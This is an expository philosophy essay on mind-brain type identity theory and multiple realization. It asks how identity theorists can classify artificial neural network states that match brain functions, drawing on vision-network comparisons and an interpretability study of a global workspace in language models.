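# How mind-brain identity theorists can classify artificial network states that match brain functions

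## The identity theory and the problem posed by artificial networks

The type identity theory is the view that each kind of mental state is identical with a kind of physical state, which in human beings is a kind of brain state. A kind here is a class that a science uses to explain and predict, because what scientists learn from some of its members holds for the others. U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart proposed the theory in the 1950s. By the mid-1970s few philosophers still held it, largely because of the argument that animals with very different nervous systems, and perhaps machines with none, could share a mental state. The machines in that argument were imaginary, but engineers have since built artificial neural networks, and some of these networks' internal states do part of what brain states do in people. Identity theorists, and philosophers who doubt the argument against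 them, now have to say what kind those states belong to.

### Smart's claim that sensations are brain processes

Smart (1959) argued in *Sensations and Brain Processes* that a person who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is reporting a process in her brain. He argued from economy, not from an experiment. Scientists increasingly described organisms as physical and chemical mechanisms, and if sensations were not brain processes, they would be the one thing this description left out. The laws connecting sensations to the brain would also be odd, since each would have to tie a sensation to a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons, whereas Smart expected the ultimate laws of nature to relate simple constituents. He called this part of his paper "largely a confession of faith".

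When Smart said that sensations are brain processes, he meant strict identity, the relation that a thing has only to itself. He thought that scientists could discover such identities, as they did when they found that lightning is an electrical discharge. He did not hold that the word "ache" means the same as some description of neurons. People talked about lightning long before anyone knew what it was, and someone ignorant of neurology can talk about aches in the same way. Nor did he hold that sensations merely accompany brain processes. A thing can correlate only with something separate from it, as footprints do with burglars, so lightning does not correlate with the discharge.

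Smart's account of sensation reports bears on machines because it does not mention neurons. He glossed the report of an after-image roughly as follows: something is going on in me that is like what goes on when I really see an orange in good light. In his view, what goes on in people turns out to be neural, but the wording would also fit a creature with something else in its head. A claim about what all creatures with the sensation have in common requires a further step.

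### Types, tokens and one-to-one identity

"Sensations are brain processes" could be a claim about kinds or a claim about individual occurrences. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* makes the difference plain. Take this string of numerals:

1 1 2

The sequence 1, 2, 1 contains two types of numeral but three tokens, because 1 occurs twice. The same distinction applies to mental states. If two people believe that it is raining, there is one type of belief with two tokens, one in each person. Token identity requires only that each token be a physical event, while type identity also requires that both be events of the same physical type.

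Whatever happens in a network while it classifies a photograph is a physical event in a chip. A philosopher can accept this token identity without conceding anything about the mind, so the dispute over networks is about types.

Type identity also has to be one-to-one. In the usual example, everything that is water is H2O and everything that is H2O is water, as an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts it. If pain were identical with both physical kind P1 and physical kind P2, then P1 and P2 would be the same kind. So if P1 and P2 are different kinds, pain is identical with at most one of them. A single creature that is in pain because it has P2, but lacks P1, is then enough to refute the identity of pain with P1.

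### Putnam's argument from multiple realizability

Hilary Putnam went looking for such creatures. His argument turns on realization, the relation in which a physical state makes it the case that a system has a certain higher-level state. There is multiple realization when relevantly different physical kinds realize one higher-level kind, and multiple realizability is the possibility of this. In its standard form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

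1. At least some mental kinds are multiply realizable by different physical kinds.
2. If a mental kind is multiply realizable by different physical kinds, it is not identical with any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical with any one physical kind.

The argument is valid. Premise 2 follows because identity is one-to-one, but "realizable" concerns what could happen, and it is not obvious that a merely possible creature can be a counterexample to a claim about actual ones. The early identity theorists were nevertheless open to such counterexamples, because they took their identities to hold by natural law, so any physically possible creature in pain would have to be in the relevant brain state too.

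The argument depends mainly on premise 1, which Putnam defended in *The Nature of Mental States* (first published in 1967) by setting out what a "brain-state theorist" has to find. There must be a physical-chemical state that any organism, not just any mammal, is in exactly when it is in pain. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of that state, and no physically possible creature that cannot feel pain may be capable of it. Putnam granted that evolution might have produced such a state, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals are physically very alike even though they evolved separately and from different kinds of cells. But the theory covers every psychological state, so a single exception would refute it, and he thought it overwhelmingly probable that some state, such as hunger, would have different physical bases in mammals and octopuses. A defender could still count "the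 mammal's state or the octopus's state" as one physical state, but Putnam dismissed this move as ad hoc.

However, he did not compare hungry octopuses with hungry mammals. Premise 1 rested on his judgment of what biologists would probably find, and later critics attacked that judgment.

Putnam's own proposal was functionalism, the view that a state belongs to a mental kind because of its causes and effects rather than its material. On this view, pain is whatever state arises from bodily damage and produces distress, the wish for relief and attempts to get it. Putnam put the idea in terms of an automaton, a system for which a table gives the probability of each next state and each output, given the present state and the inputs. He also observed that similar behavior in two systems is some reason to suspect a similar functional organization, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical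 details.

### Fodor's extension to the special sciences

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument from psychology to every science other than basic physics. He argued against a strict form of reductionism. Suppose a science such as economics has a law that S1 situations bring about S2 situations. Reducing this law requires a physical law that P1 situations bring about P2 situations, and "bridge laws" that pair S1 with P1 and S2 with P2. On this view, every kind in economics would correspond to a kind in physics.

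Fodor thought this very unlikely, and his example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. The law concerns monetary exchanges, which people make by handing over strings of wampum or dollar bills, or by signing checks. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and Fodor denied that such a list picks out a kind. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat, but it is not a law that sunlight-or-friction causes carbohydrates-or-heat. If economists instead recognized a separate kind of money for each physical form, they would have no general laws of money left to state. Fodor therefore denied that the kinds of economics or psychology correspond to physical kinds, though he accepted that every economic or psychological event is a physical event.

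He gave two reasons in the case of psychology. Nervous systems may reach the same psychological end by many different neural means. It also seemed to him increasingly likely that there could be automata that satisfy psychological descriptions but no neurological description. He wrote that reductionism was "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation". He also said that his reasons were not conclusive and that the matter was ultimately empirical.

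The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, later critics of multiple realization, dispute the money example in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*. They point out that Gresham's law depends on the material and physical condition of money. When coins wear down or somebody shaves metal off them, people spend the light coins and keep the heavy ones. This reply weakens the example more than the general thesis, because a law can depend on some physical features of its instances and still cover instances that differ greatly in others.

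### The modest identity theory

In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro mainly dispute Putnam's first premise. They treat the choice between theories of mind as an ordinary scientific choice, to be decided by evidence. They examine the best-known supposed cases of multiple realization, then three broader reasons to expect more of them: the brain's capacity to reorganize itself, the tendency of separate lineages to evolve similar abilities, and artificial intelligence. They conclude that the evidence for multiple realization is much weaker than philosophers commonly suppose. This conclusion depends largely on what counts as multiple realization, for which they propose four criteria.

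Polger and Shapiro defend a more modest identity theory than that of the 1950s. On OUPblog, they call it "a limited sort of identity theory": some psychological kinds are identical with neural kinds, while others may have several realizers, and good evidence for some cases of the latter sort may already exist. Levin (2016), in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, quotes their summary that the best overall model of mind and brain "makes substantial and important uses of identities". This theory gives up the generality that Putnam's objection relied on, so a single counterexample, such as a hungry octopus, no longer refutes it. But its defenders have to argue for each identity separately, and cannot infer from the theory alone that a given mental state is a brain state.

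Polger and Shapiro claim that nobody has given sufficient reason to believe in large-scale multiple realization, or even in its possibility, though they do not claim that it is impossible. In *Evidence and Modality*, they argue that a shortage of actual cases makes the possibility harder to establish, because they know of no way to learn what is possible without evidence about how the world is. On this view, a philosopher who lacks actual cases cannot fall back on conceivable ones, such as an android with beliefs. As they put it in a line that Levin quotes from their book, "stories about Commander Data are not data" (Commander Data is an android in *Star Trek*). Philosophers who trust thought experiments as a guide to possibility will not accept this, but the dispute matters less once there are actual machines to inspect.

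### What a network state is

An artificial neural network is a system of many simple units that a computer simulates. Each unit receives numbers from other units or from the input, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. The number that comes out is the unit's activation:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the rule. A common rule replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. With inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a constant of 0.1, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1, so the activation is 0.7. If the second input rises to 3, the sum falls to −0.3 and the activation is zero.

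Engineers usually arrange the units in layers, so that the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. In a vision network, the input is the brightness and color of the points in an image, and the output may be a score for each of a thousand labels. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. A training program sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the desired one, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

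A network state is a pattern of activity, a direction, or a circuit in an artificial network, identified by what it does. A direction is a weighted combination of activations, which may, for example, have a high value whenever the input image contains a face. A circuit is a group of units and connections that together carry out a step of the processing.

This description does not specify the hardware. The same trained network can run on different makes of chip, which store and multiply its numbers in different ways. This creates a risk of confusing two things that Polger and Shapiro separate in their discussion of computers generally: the state of a mathematical object, which has no physical properties, and the state of a physical machine described with most of the detail left out. Only the physical machine's state could be identical to something in a brain, or belong to the same kind as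 it.

### From imagined machines to real ones

In the older debate, philosophers could stipulate everything about the artificial case, such as that an android was in pain and that its insides were unlike a brain. Levin reports that Polger and Shapiro objected to the stipulated difference, holding that it begs the question to assume that a machine psychologically like us would have processing units relevantly different from ours. Levin replies that if silicon circuits can count as relevantly like neurons, the standard of likeness is very loose, and the case may be one of multiple realization after all. Neither side could get much further because they had only imaginary machines to discuss.

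Researchers can record every activation in a real network, change one and see what happens to the output, and compare their records with recordings from a brain. They sometimes find a match, a measured likeness between network and brain in behavior, internal activity or causal role. But no one is entitled to assume that the network perceives or believes anything, as the stories let us assume of their subjects. Anyone who offers the network as an instance of Putnam's first premise has to show both that it shares a psychological state with us and that the physical difference is of the relevant sort.

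Suppose that a network state matches the brain state by which people recognize objects. An identity theorist can classify it in four ways. Kind splitting replaces the supposed common kind with narrower ones, such as human object recognition and network object recognition. The behavior-only view holds that the network and the person behave alike but share no psychological state. The third option assigns both states to a coarse-grained kind, which is a physical or functional kind described in little enough detail to include both. Local reduction identifies the mental state with a physical state only within one sort of system, so object recognition is one physical state in humans and may be a different one in networks.

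## Stating what the network and the brain share

Researchers who report that a network matches a brain function may have found any of four kinds of match. The network may give the same outputs as a person or make the same errors. Its internal activity may predict the activity of neurons. Or one of its states may have the same causal role as a brain state, so that changing it has the same effects as changing the brain state. A network can match the brain in one of these ways but not the others, and an identity theorist has something different to classify in each case.

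### Outputs and errors

Outputs are the easiest to compare. An experimenter can show the same photographs to people and to a network and count how often each labels them correctly, or check how well a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments reproduces people's choices. Even if the outputs match, the processes that produce them may differ. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, warns that an answer can take many physical forms even if the process behind it cannot. A chess program may display its move, speak it or push a wooden piece, and we count these as the same move because we can easily translate between them. We can do this without knowing how the program, or a grandmaster, arrived at the move.

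Errors reveal more. Two students who each answer 80 percent of the questions on a test may have learned in quite different ways, but if they miss the same questions, a teacher will suspect a common cause. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applies this idea to networks and human observers with a measure called error consistency, which is a standard statistic, Cohen's kappa. Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. Accurate observers will often agree by luck, so the measure discounts the agreement that independent errors would produce:

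kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two observers each label 80 percent of 200 images correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so they would agree on 68 percent by chance. If they agree on 75 percent, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. Both would then fail on 15 images, compared with 8 if their errors were independent. A kappa of 1 would mean that they fail on the same images.

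Kappa corrects for chance, but a difference in accuracy still limits it. If one observer is right on 95 percent of the images and the other on 60 percent, they can agree on at most 65 percent, while chance alone gives 59. The highest possible kappa is then about 0.15, even if the worse observer misses every image the better one misses. Shared habits can raise kappa, since two observers who both answer "dog" when unsure will tend to succeed and fail on the same images. Even between equally accurate and unbiased observers, a high kappa has more than one explanation, because a blurred photograph would be hard for almost any visual system.

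### Predicting neural activity

To test the third kind of match, experimenters record from neurons while an animal looks at images, and they run the same images through a network. For each neuron, they use some of the images to find the weighted sum of network activations that best fits its responses. They then use that sum to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images. The usual score is explained variance:

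explained variance = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the neuron's mean response)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the network does no better than guessing the neuron's average response every time.

No model can explain all of a real neuron's variance, because the neuron responds somewhat differently each time the animal sees the same picture. Experimenters repeat images to estimate the share of the variance that depends on the image, which is called the noise ceiling. If the image accounts for 60 percent of a neuron's variance and the network's prediction explains 30 percent, the network has explained half of what it could have. Some researchers report the raw figure (here, 30 percent) and others the corrected one (50 percent), so readers have to check which figure a paper reports.

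The experimenters choose the weighted sum, so it can draw on any information in the activations, including information that the network's later layers ignore. A good score therefore shows that the network contains information about the neuron's response in an accessible form, but not that the network uses this information as the brain does.

### Having the same causal role

Experimenters test a state's causal role by changing the state and observing the effects. In a network, they can set an activation to zero or replace one pattern with another, then let the computation continue. Neuroscientists can stimulate or silence groups of neurons in animals, but much less precisely, and they can seldom do so in people. A comparison may therefore rest on interventions in the network but only on theory and indirect evidence about the brain.

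The result also depends on how fully someone has described the role. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, distinguish a strict and a loose sense of "implementation". In the strict sense, a theorist specifies every state and transition in advance, as the rules of chess do, so a game with different rules isn't chess. Cognitive scientists rarely have such a specification. "Executive function", for instance, is vague enough to cover quite different systems. McGrath and Russin accept the loose sense but accuse Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn of switching between the two. In their reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn counted networks as implementations of existing psychological theory in the loose sense, then relied on the strict sense to conclude that psychologists had nothing to learn from them. Someone arguing for machine minds could make a similar switch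 by showing that a network state loosely fits a psychological role and then treating that role as exactly the one the brain state has.

### Object recognition and the inferior temporal cortex

The inferior temporal cortex is a late region of the primate visual pathway where neurons respond to complex shapes and objects. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared recordings from this region in macaque monkeys with the activity of networks they had optimized to categorize objects. They optimized the networks without neural data, which they used only to fit the weighted sums of network activity that predicted each neuron's responses. Networks that categorized objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better, and the best one explained about half of the explainable variance. The result suggested that systems that become good at this task tend to develop similar internal activity,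 whether they evolved or were trained by engineers.

Comparisons of errors are less favorable. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports values of kappa for networks and for recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. The decisions come from decoders, simple programs that read a choice about each image from the recorded activity:

| Pair compared | Kappa |
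|---|---|
| Network and monkey | 0.13 ± 0.04 |
| Monkey and monkey | 0.22 |
| Network and network | 0.23 ± 0.07 |

The benchmark for the networks is 0.22, the value for two monkeys, rather than 1, and they reach a little over half of it. The monkeys have the same sort of brain and presumably the same capacity to recognize objects, yet their errors overlap only about as much as those of the two observers in the worked example. *Beyond accuracy* likewise compares humans with each other as well as with networks. Earlier work had reported low consistency between humans and networks and very high consistency between networks. The 2025 paper attributes the low values at least partly to gaps in accuracy, and the high ones to biases in the decoders.

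The monkeys' "errors" in this comparison are the decoder's outputs, not choices the animals made, so the figures belong partly to the third sense of match as well as the second. Neither these figures nor the 2014 result came from intervening on a network or a brain, so they don't test the causal role of the matching activity.

### A global workspace in a language model

The second case involves global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialized processors working in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. The person can then report the information, hold it in mind and reason with it. On July 6, 2026, Anthropic announced in *A global workspace in language models* that its researchers had found something similar in its Claude models. Interventions are central to the evidence, which is presented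 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions in this list that dispose the model to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. They calculated how a tiny change to the list at one layer would alter the list at the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

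J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

Here h is the list of numbers, t is the token where the change occurs, and t′ is that token or any later one. A fixed table in the model turns the final list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and combining J with this table gives one direction per token. The averaging separates a general disposition to say "spider" from a link that exists only in one sentence. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens and call the set of activity patterns that combine a few of these directions the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations.

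The researchers then swapped one direction for another. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model outputs 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the output, but its direction is active in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model output 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, the swap produced the answer matching the new concept in 70 percent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. To check that the effect was specific to the J-space, the researchers found the intermediate concept by a different method and split its representation in two. Swapping the part inside the J-space, typically 10 to 15 percent of the variance, changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent once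 the researchers prevented the remainder from acting through the J-space.

Another experiment used a passage in Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" was equally active in every task, but it had a causal role in only some of them. When the researchers replaced it with "French", the model named French as the language of the passage and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that they had inserted. A decoder alone would not have shown which tasks depended on the direction.

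Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has five functional signatures of a workspace. The model can report the J-space's contents, bring a concept into it on instruction, use it in silent reasoning, and apply the same content in many operations, while routine processing continues without it. The numerical results are weakest for applying the same content in many operations. When the researchers exchanged one concept for another across sixteen operations, the model gave the fitting answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange.

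They also claim that the J-space has three structural signatures. It works in this way only in a middle band of layers, its capacity is limited, and later components amplify its directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. About 25 directions are active at once, but when the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words are present in the J-space at a time.

### What the commentators accepted

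Anthropic invited three responses, published together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, called the finding a landmark but listed differences from the brain. In brains, information enters the workspace by "ignition", a sudden, self-amplifying change that happens fully or not at all. They thought ignition had not yet been fully demonstrated in the model, although a later experiment gave some evidence of it. In that experiment, Gurnee and colleagues fed in a blend of two country names. The early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, while the middle layers settled on one country or the other.

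Two further differences concern how the workspace is built. Loops between brain regions sustain activity in the human workspace, whereas a language model passes activity forward through its layers and loops only by reading its own output. The theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long fibers, while the J-space consists of directions across ordinary units that also carry other information. Dehaene and Naccache call the missing loops a key difference, but they consider the lack of dedicated neurons largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously. An identity theorist cannot dismiss that lack as readily, because she has to decide whether details of this sort separate one kind of state from another.

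Patrick Butlin and three colleagues separated three claims. The weakest is that some representations in the model are available for report and reasoning, and the group found strong support for it. A stronger claim is that these representations form one unified stream with shared mechanisms. The strongest is that the stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes. The group did not consider the second claim settled. The lens selects directions because they affect later output, so these directions might have little else in common.

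Anthropic built the models, devised the lens and chose the commentators, so independence is a concern. The best outside check so far comes from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who tried to replicate the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda was persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but offered no strong opinion on the analogy with the brain. His team reproduced the experiments across languages and found a weak effect on verbal report. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of the team's errors or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, exchanging the final answer worked better than exchanging the intermediate concept, so those trials do not show that the model relied on an intermediate step. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which includes a small reproduction on an open model, concludes that the work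 does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### A state of the chip or of the network

In both cases, the evidence about the machine concerns its outputs and activations. Activations are numbers, so an identity theorist has to say which physical state of the machine they describe.

The theorist could choose a state of the chip, meaning a pattern of electrical charge in memory cells and arithmetic circuits. Such a state is as physical as anything in a brain, but it varies with the make of chip. One common 16-bit format stores 0.7 as roughly 0.6992, and another stores it as roughly 0.7002. A processor may use the same circuits for one layer and then the next, and operators often divide a large model among several processors. Moving the model to new hardware would therefore change the candidate state, even if the model's answers stayed the same, and the theorist could end up with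 a separate machine kind for every chip design. She would also lack supporting measurements, because nobody in either case compared the charges in a processor with anything in cortex.

She could instead choose a state of the network, which is still a physical state of the running machine, but which she describes only by its activations and how they affect one another. Described this way, the state stays the same when the processor changes, and it is useful for prediction. Replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6 on any hardware that runs the model correctly, and describing the transistors would add nothing to that prediction. This makes the network state a better candidate for a scientific kind than the chip state.

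Describing a state by its causes and effects, without mentioning its material, is close to functionalism. An identity theorist who accepts this description for the machine must explain why she does not describe the brain in the same way. She also needs a rule for when a physical process counts as having certain activations, because someone with enough freedom in assigning numbers to physical states could find almost any pattern in almost any complicated object. She can exclude most of these assignments by requiring that the physical parts interact as the network description specifies, and that they would have done so with other inputs too.

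Timing is harder to include in a description that fits both the network and the brain. A network has the same activations whether the processor takes a millisecond or an hour, but Cao argues that the function of many mental states depends on how fast they respond and how well they keep pace with the environment. A theorist who agrees has to put some facts about the hardware back into the description, so a network could lose the state when it is moved to a different processor.

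Despite these drawbacks, anyone who wants to use the measured matches has to classify the network state rather than the chip, because the measurements relate brains to networks, not chips. A theorist who insists on classifying the chip can deny that brain and machine share a physical kind, but she cannot cite kappa or the Jacobian lens as evidence for or against her view.

### Mistaking one match for another

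It is a mistake to state one sort of match as if it were another. McGrath and Russin come close to this in their introduction, which says that networks have proved highly predictive of human neural responses and then suggests that the networks' capacities may be more human-like than a naïve assessment implies. They hedge the suggestion and also cite evidence that grammatical structure inside language models causally affects output. But predicting neural responses is a match in the third sense, and by itself it is weak evidence about capacities. One of their two sources for the claim about human neural responses is the 2014 work by Yamins and colleagues, who recorded from monkeys.

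Similar errors can occur with each of the other measures. A high kappa between two networks can result from biased decoders rather than a common strategy. Researchers who train a probe to read a fact from a language model's activations may conclude that the model believes it, but the Spanish passage shows that information can be present without affecting the task. The phrase "global workspace" can lead to a larger mistake. Butlin and colleagues accept Anthropic's use of it but point out that readers can naturally take it to mean more than a privileged set of representations. Gurnee and colleagues themselves deny that the models reproduce the full architecture that global workspace theory ascribes to the brain.

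People can also mistake a match between a network and a brain for a physical match between silicon and neurons. If a reporter cites a prediction score as evidence that a chip contains the same state as a visual cortex, she is claiming a physical likeness that nobody tested. The opposite inference is just as weak, because the difference in material between silicon and neurons does not establish that the network state and the brain state differ in a way that matters to psychology.

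## Testing whether the match is a case of multiple realization

Polger and Shapiro deny that similar performance in different materials is enough for multiple realization. A vision network that labels photographs as a person would, but runs on silicon instead of neurons, therefore resembles the counterexample to identity theory that Putnam wanted but may not be one. By 2016, they had developed Shapiro's 2000 argument about corkscrews into a test with four criteria. The test is harder to apply to a network than to a corkscrew because it requires a science that classifies both neurons and network units.

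### Shapiro's dilemma

Corkscrews differ in color, metal and mechanism. In his 2000 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, Shapiro asked which of these differences give the kind "corkscrew" more than one realization. Color does not, because it has no effect on pulling corks. Shapiro thought the same of metal, since steel and aluminum corkscrews share all the properties that make them suitable for pulling corks. Mechanism does, as when a waiter's corkscrew has one hinged lever that rests on the rim of the bottle and a winged corkscrew has two levers that the user pushes down. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* notes that Shapiro accepted these as two realizations.

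He then posed a dilemma about any two things that seem to do the same job in different ways:

1. Either they differ in their causally relevant properties, meaning those that affect how they do the job, or they do not.
2. If they do not differ, there is only one realization, as with the steel and aluminum corkscrews.
3. If they do differ, they have few such properties in common, so few laws are true of both, and those few are "numbingly dull".
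4. So the kind either has one realization or is of little use to a science.

Shapiro's examples of dull laws are that all mousetraps can catch mice and that camera eyes and compound eyes both let animals see. Someone who accepts step 3 can still call the kind multiply realized, but can no longer justify the kind by the generalizations it supports. Jaegwon Kim earlier reached a similar conclusion from premises about causal powers.

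Step 3 is the weak point, because things that differ in some relevant properties may share many others. Waiter's and winged corkscrews both drive a metal spiral into the cork and lift it by leverage. Both fail if the cork crumbles, and both are easier to use with a longer lever. The same may be true of a vision network and a visual cortex. If learning to categorize objects generally produces activity like that of the visual cortex, as the work of Yamins and colleagues suggested, the law is not dull. To settle the network case, a theorist has to examine which relevant properties the two systems share and which they do not.

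### Couch's two conditions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Couch (2004) held that anyone defending a supposed case of multiple realization must show that the physical states are distinct in type and that the functional properties are identical in type. A critic needs to defeat only one of these claims, and which one can vary from case to case.

Couch's example was the eyes of octopuses and primates. Putnam had cited their physical likeness, but Couch stressed their differences. The two kinds of eye have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. Their functions are only similar, while the argument against the identity theory requires identical functions. Couch added that scientists who discover a physical difference usually look for a functional one.

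If this standard were applied so strictly that any measurable difference counted as a difference in function, no two people would share the capacity to recognize objects, because people also differ in reaction time and in which photographs they misread. A usable test has to allow for variation among individuals.

### The four criteria

Shapiro and Polger published such a test in 2012 and revised it for *The Multiple Realization Book*. In the book's version, which Levin quotes in full, things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind when they meet four criteria. The names are added here for convenience:

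1. **Shared kind.** As and Bs belong to the same kind in one science or model.
2. **Lower-level difference.** They belong to different kinds in another science or model.
3. **Relevance.** The factors that separate them in the second science are among those that unite them in the first.
4. **More than individual variation.** The relevant differences between them are distinct from the variation that the first science already recognizes within the kind.

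In *On Multiple Realization*, on the Blog of the APA, Polger and Shapiro illustrate the criteria with watches. Digital and analogue watches meet them all because both are watches, a jeweler who repairs them would treat them as different kinds of thing, and their different mechanisms enable each to keep time. An hourglass isn't enough like a watch to meet the shared-kind criterion. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length show only individual variation. Polger and Shapiro's précis of the book uses corkscrews to distinguish the last two criteria. A difference in handle color fails the relevance criterion because it doesn't affect how a corkscrew pulls corks, while a small difference in handle length is relevant but still only an individual difference.

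The fourth criterion required the relevant differences to be "greater than" individual differences in the 2012 version, and "distinct from" them in the 2016 version. A corkscrew with a meter-long handle differs from ordinary corkscrews more than they differ from each other, but in the same respect, so it would meet the 2012 criterion and arguably fail the 2016 one.

Kenneth Aizawa, a philosopher who defends multiple realization, asked in the comments on the précis whether the criteria were necessary or only sufficient. Polger and Shapiro answered that the criteria are both necessary and sufficient for evidence of multiple realization as they currently understand it, though they might add more.

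### Eyes, ferrets and birds

In 2012, Shapiro and Polger argued that camera eyes, like ours, and compound eyes, like those of insects, are not a case of multiple realization. On a coarse description, both do the same thing in the same way. On a fine description, they respond to different ranges of light, so they do different things in different ways. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the 2016 book counts the same pair as multiple realization. The verdict probably changed because the two discussions compared different features of the eyes. The 2012 discussion concerned light-sensitive chemicals, but the eyes also differ in their optics. A camera eye focuses light through a single lens, while a compound eye gathers it through many small facets, which is more like the difference between one lever and two.

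Experimenters rerouted nerve fibers in developing ferrets so that signals from the retina reached the auditory cortex. The animals could see, which suggested that two different parts of the brain could realize vision. According to Levin, Polger and Shapiro reply that the rewired ferrets did worse than normal ones on visual discrimination tasks, so their capacities were not quite the same. They add that the ferrets' vision approached the normal standard only to the degree that cells in the auditory cortex had rearranged themselves to resemble those of the visual cortex. On this account, the realizers differed only where the function did. Godman's review of the book says the case falls short on both relevance and individual variation.

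Levin wonders whether similar structure is enough to put the two cortexes in one physical kind, or whether the kind is functional. This question becomes pressing when one of the realizers is an artificial network, which has no cells.

In *Bird Brains*, Polger and Shapiro (2017) discuss birds, which hear well without a neocortex, the layered sheet of tissue that processes sound in mammals. Birds instead use a structure whose cells form ball-like clusters. Polger and Shapiro provisionally grant that birds and mammals share the psychological capacity, but dispute that the neural mechanisms differ. They cite the neuroscientist Harvey Karten's finding that the cells involved are very similar in form in both groups and connect to one another in nearly the same way. Since neurons and circuits are the working parts of brains, Polger and Shapiro conclude that the difference between layers and clusters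 is irrelevant and that both groups hear by the same kind of neural mechanism.

### The missing common science

Neuroscientists study both birds and mammals, so they could settle which differences between them mattered. They cannot do this for differences between brains and artificial networks. In 2018 Polger and Shapiro explained that by a science's taxonomy they mean whatever that science treats as belonging to its domain. Artificial units lie outside the domain of neuroscience, so neuroscientists do not classify them at all, even as a different kind of neuron. Engineers likewise have no categories for cortical cells. A theorist could combine the two fields' categories and declare them different, but then any two things from separate sciences would meet the lower-level criterion.

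Physicists and chemists would classify silicon and neural tissue as different kinds. But this difference may be irrelevant, like the one between steel and aluminum, since the measured matches between networks and brains do not depend on it. A theorist who relied on chemistry would easily meet the lower-level criterion but struggle to show that the chemical difference is relevant.

Computational neuroscience is a better candidate. Its practitioners already model brain areas as networks of connected units, and they can compare these models with artificial networks in the same terms: whether activity only moves forward or also travels around loops, whether units send continuous values or timed pulses, and how connections change with learning. But such a description covers only how the parts interact, so Levin's question about the ferrets applies again. The result will also depend on how much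 detail the modelers include, a problem of grain that William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised about multiple realization in general.

### The vision case

Suppose psychology supplies the shared kind, object recognition, and computational neuroscience supplies the lower-level classification. Polger and Shapiro do not accept matching behavior as proof of a shared psychological function, so a network does not meet the shared-kind criterion just by labeling images correctly. If psychologists define object recognition as sorting objects into categories despite changes in position, size and lighting, a good network has this capacity. If the definition also covers which images are hard for a system, how fast it responds and what it can do with the result, the network may not have it. As with the birds, one can provisionally grant that the capacity is shared and continue the test.

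The lower-level difference is easy to find. Many vision networks pass activity forward once, while the visual cortex has numerous connections from later areas back to earlier ones. Computational neuroscientists would count this as a difference in architecture.

Whether the network's lack of feedback loops is a relevant difference depends on what it explains. The network's many layers may serve the same function as repeated passes around the loops in the cortex. If so, the two systems would succeed by different means, like the two corkscrews. But if the missing loops explain only why the network fails on images that monkeys get right, the case would resemble that of the ferrets. Experimenters could investigate by removing layers from the network and disrupting feedback in animals, and the question remains open without such interventions.

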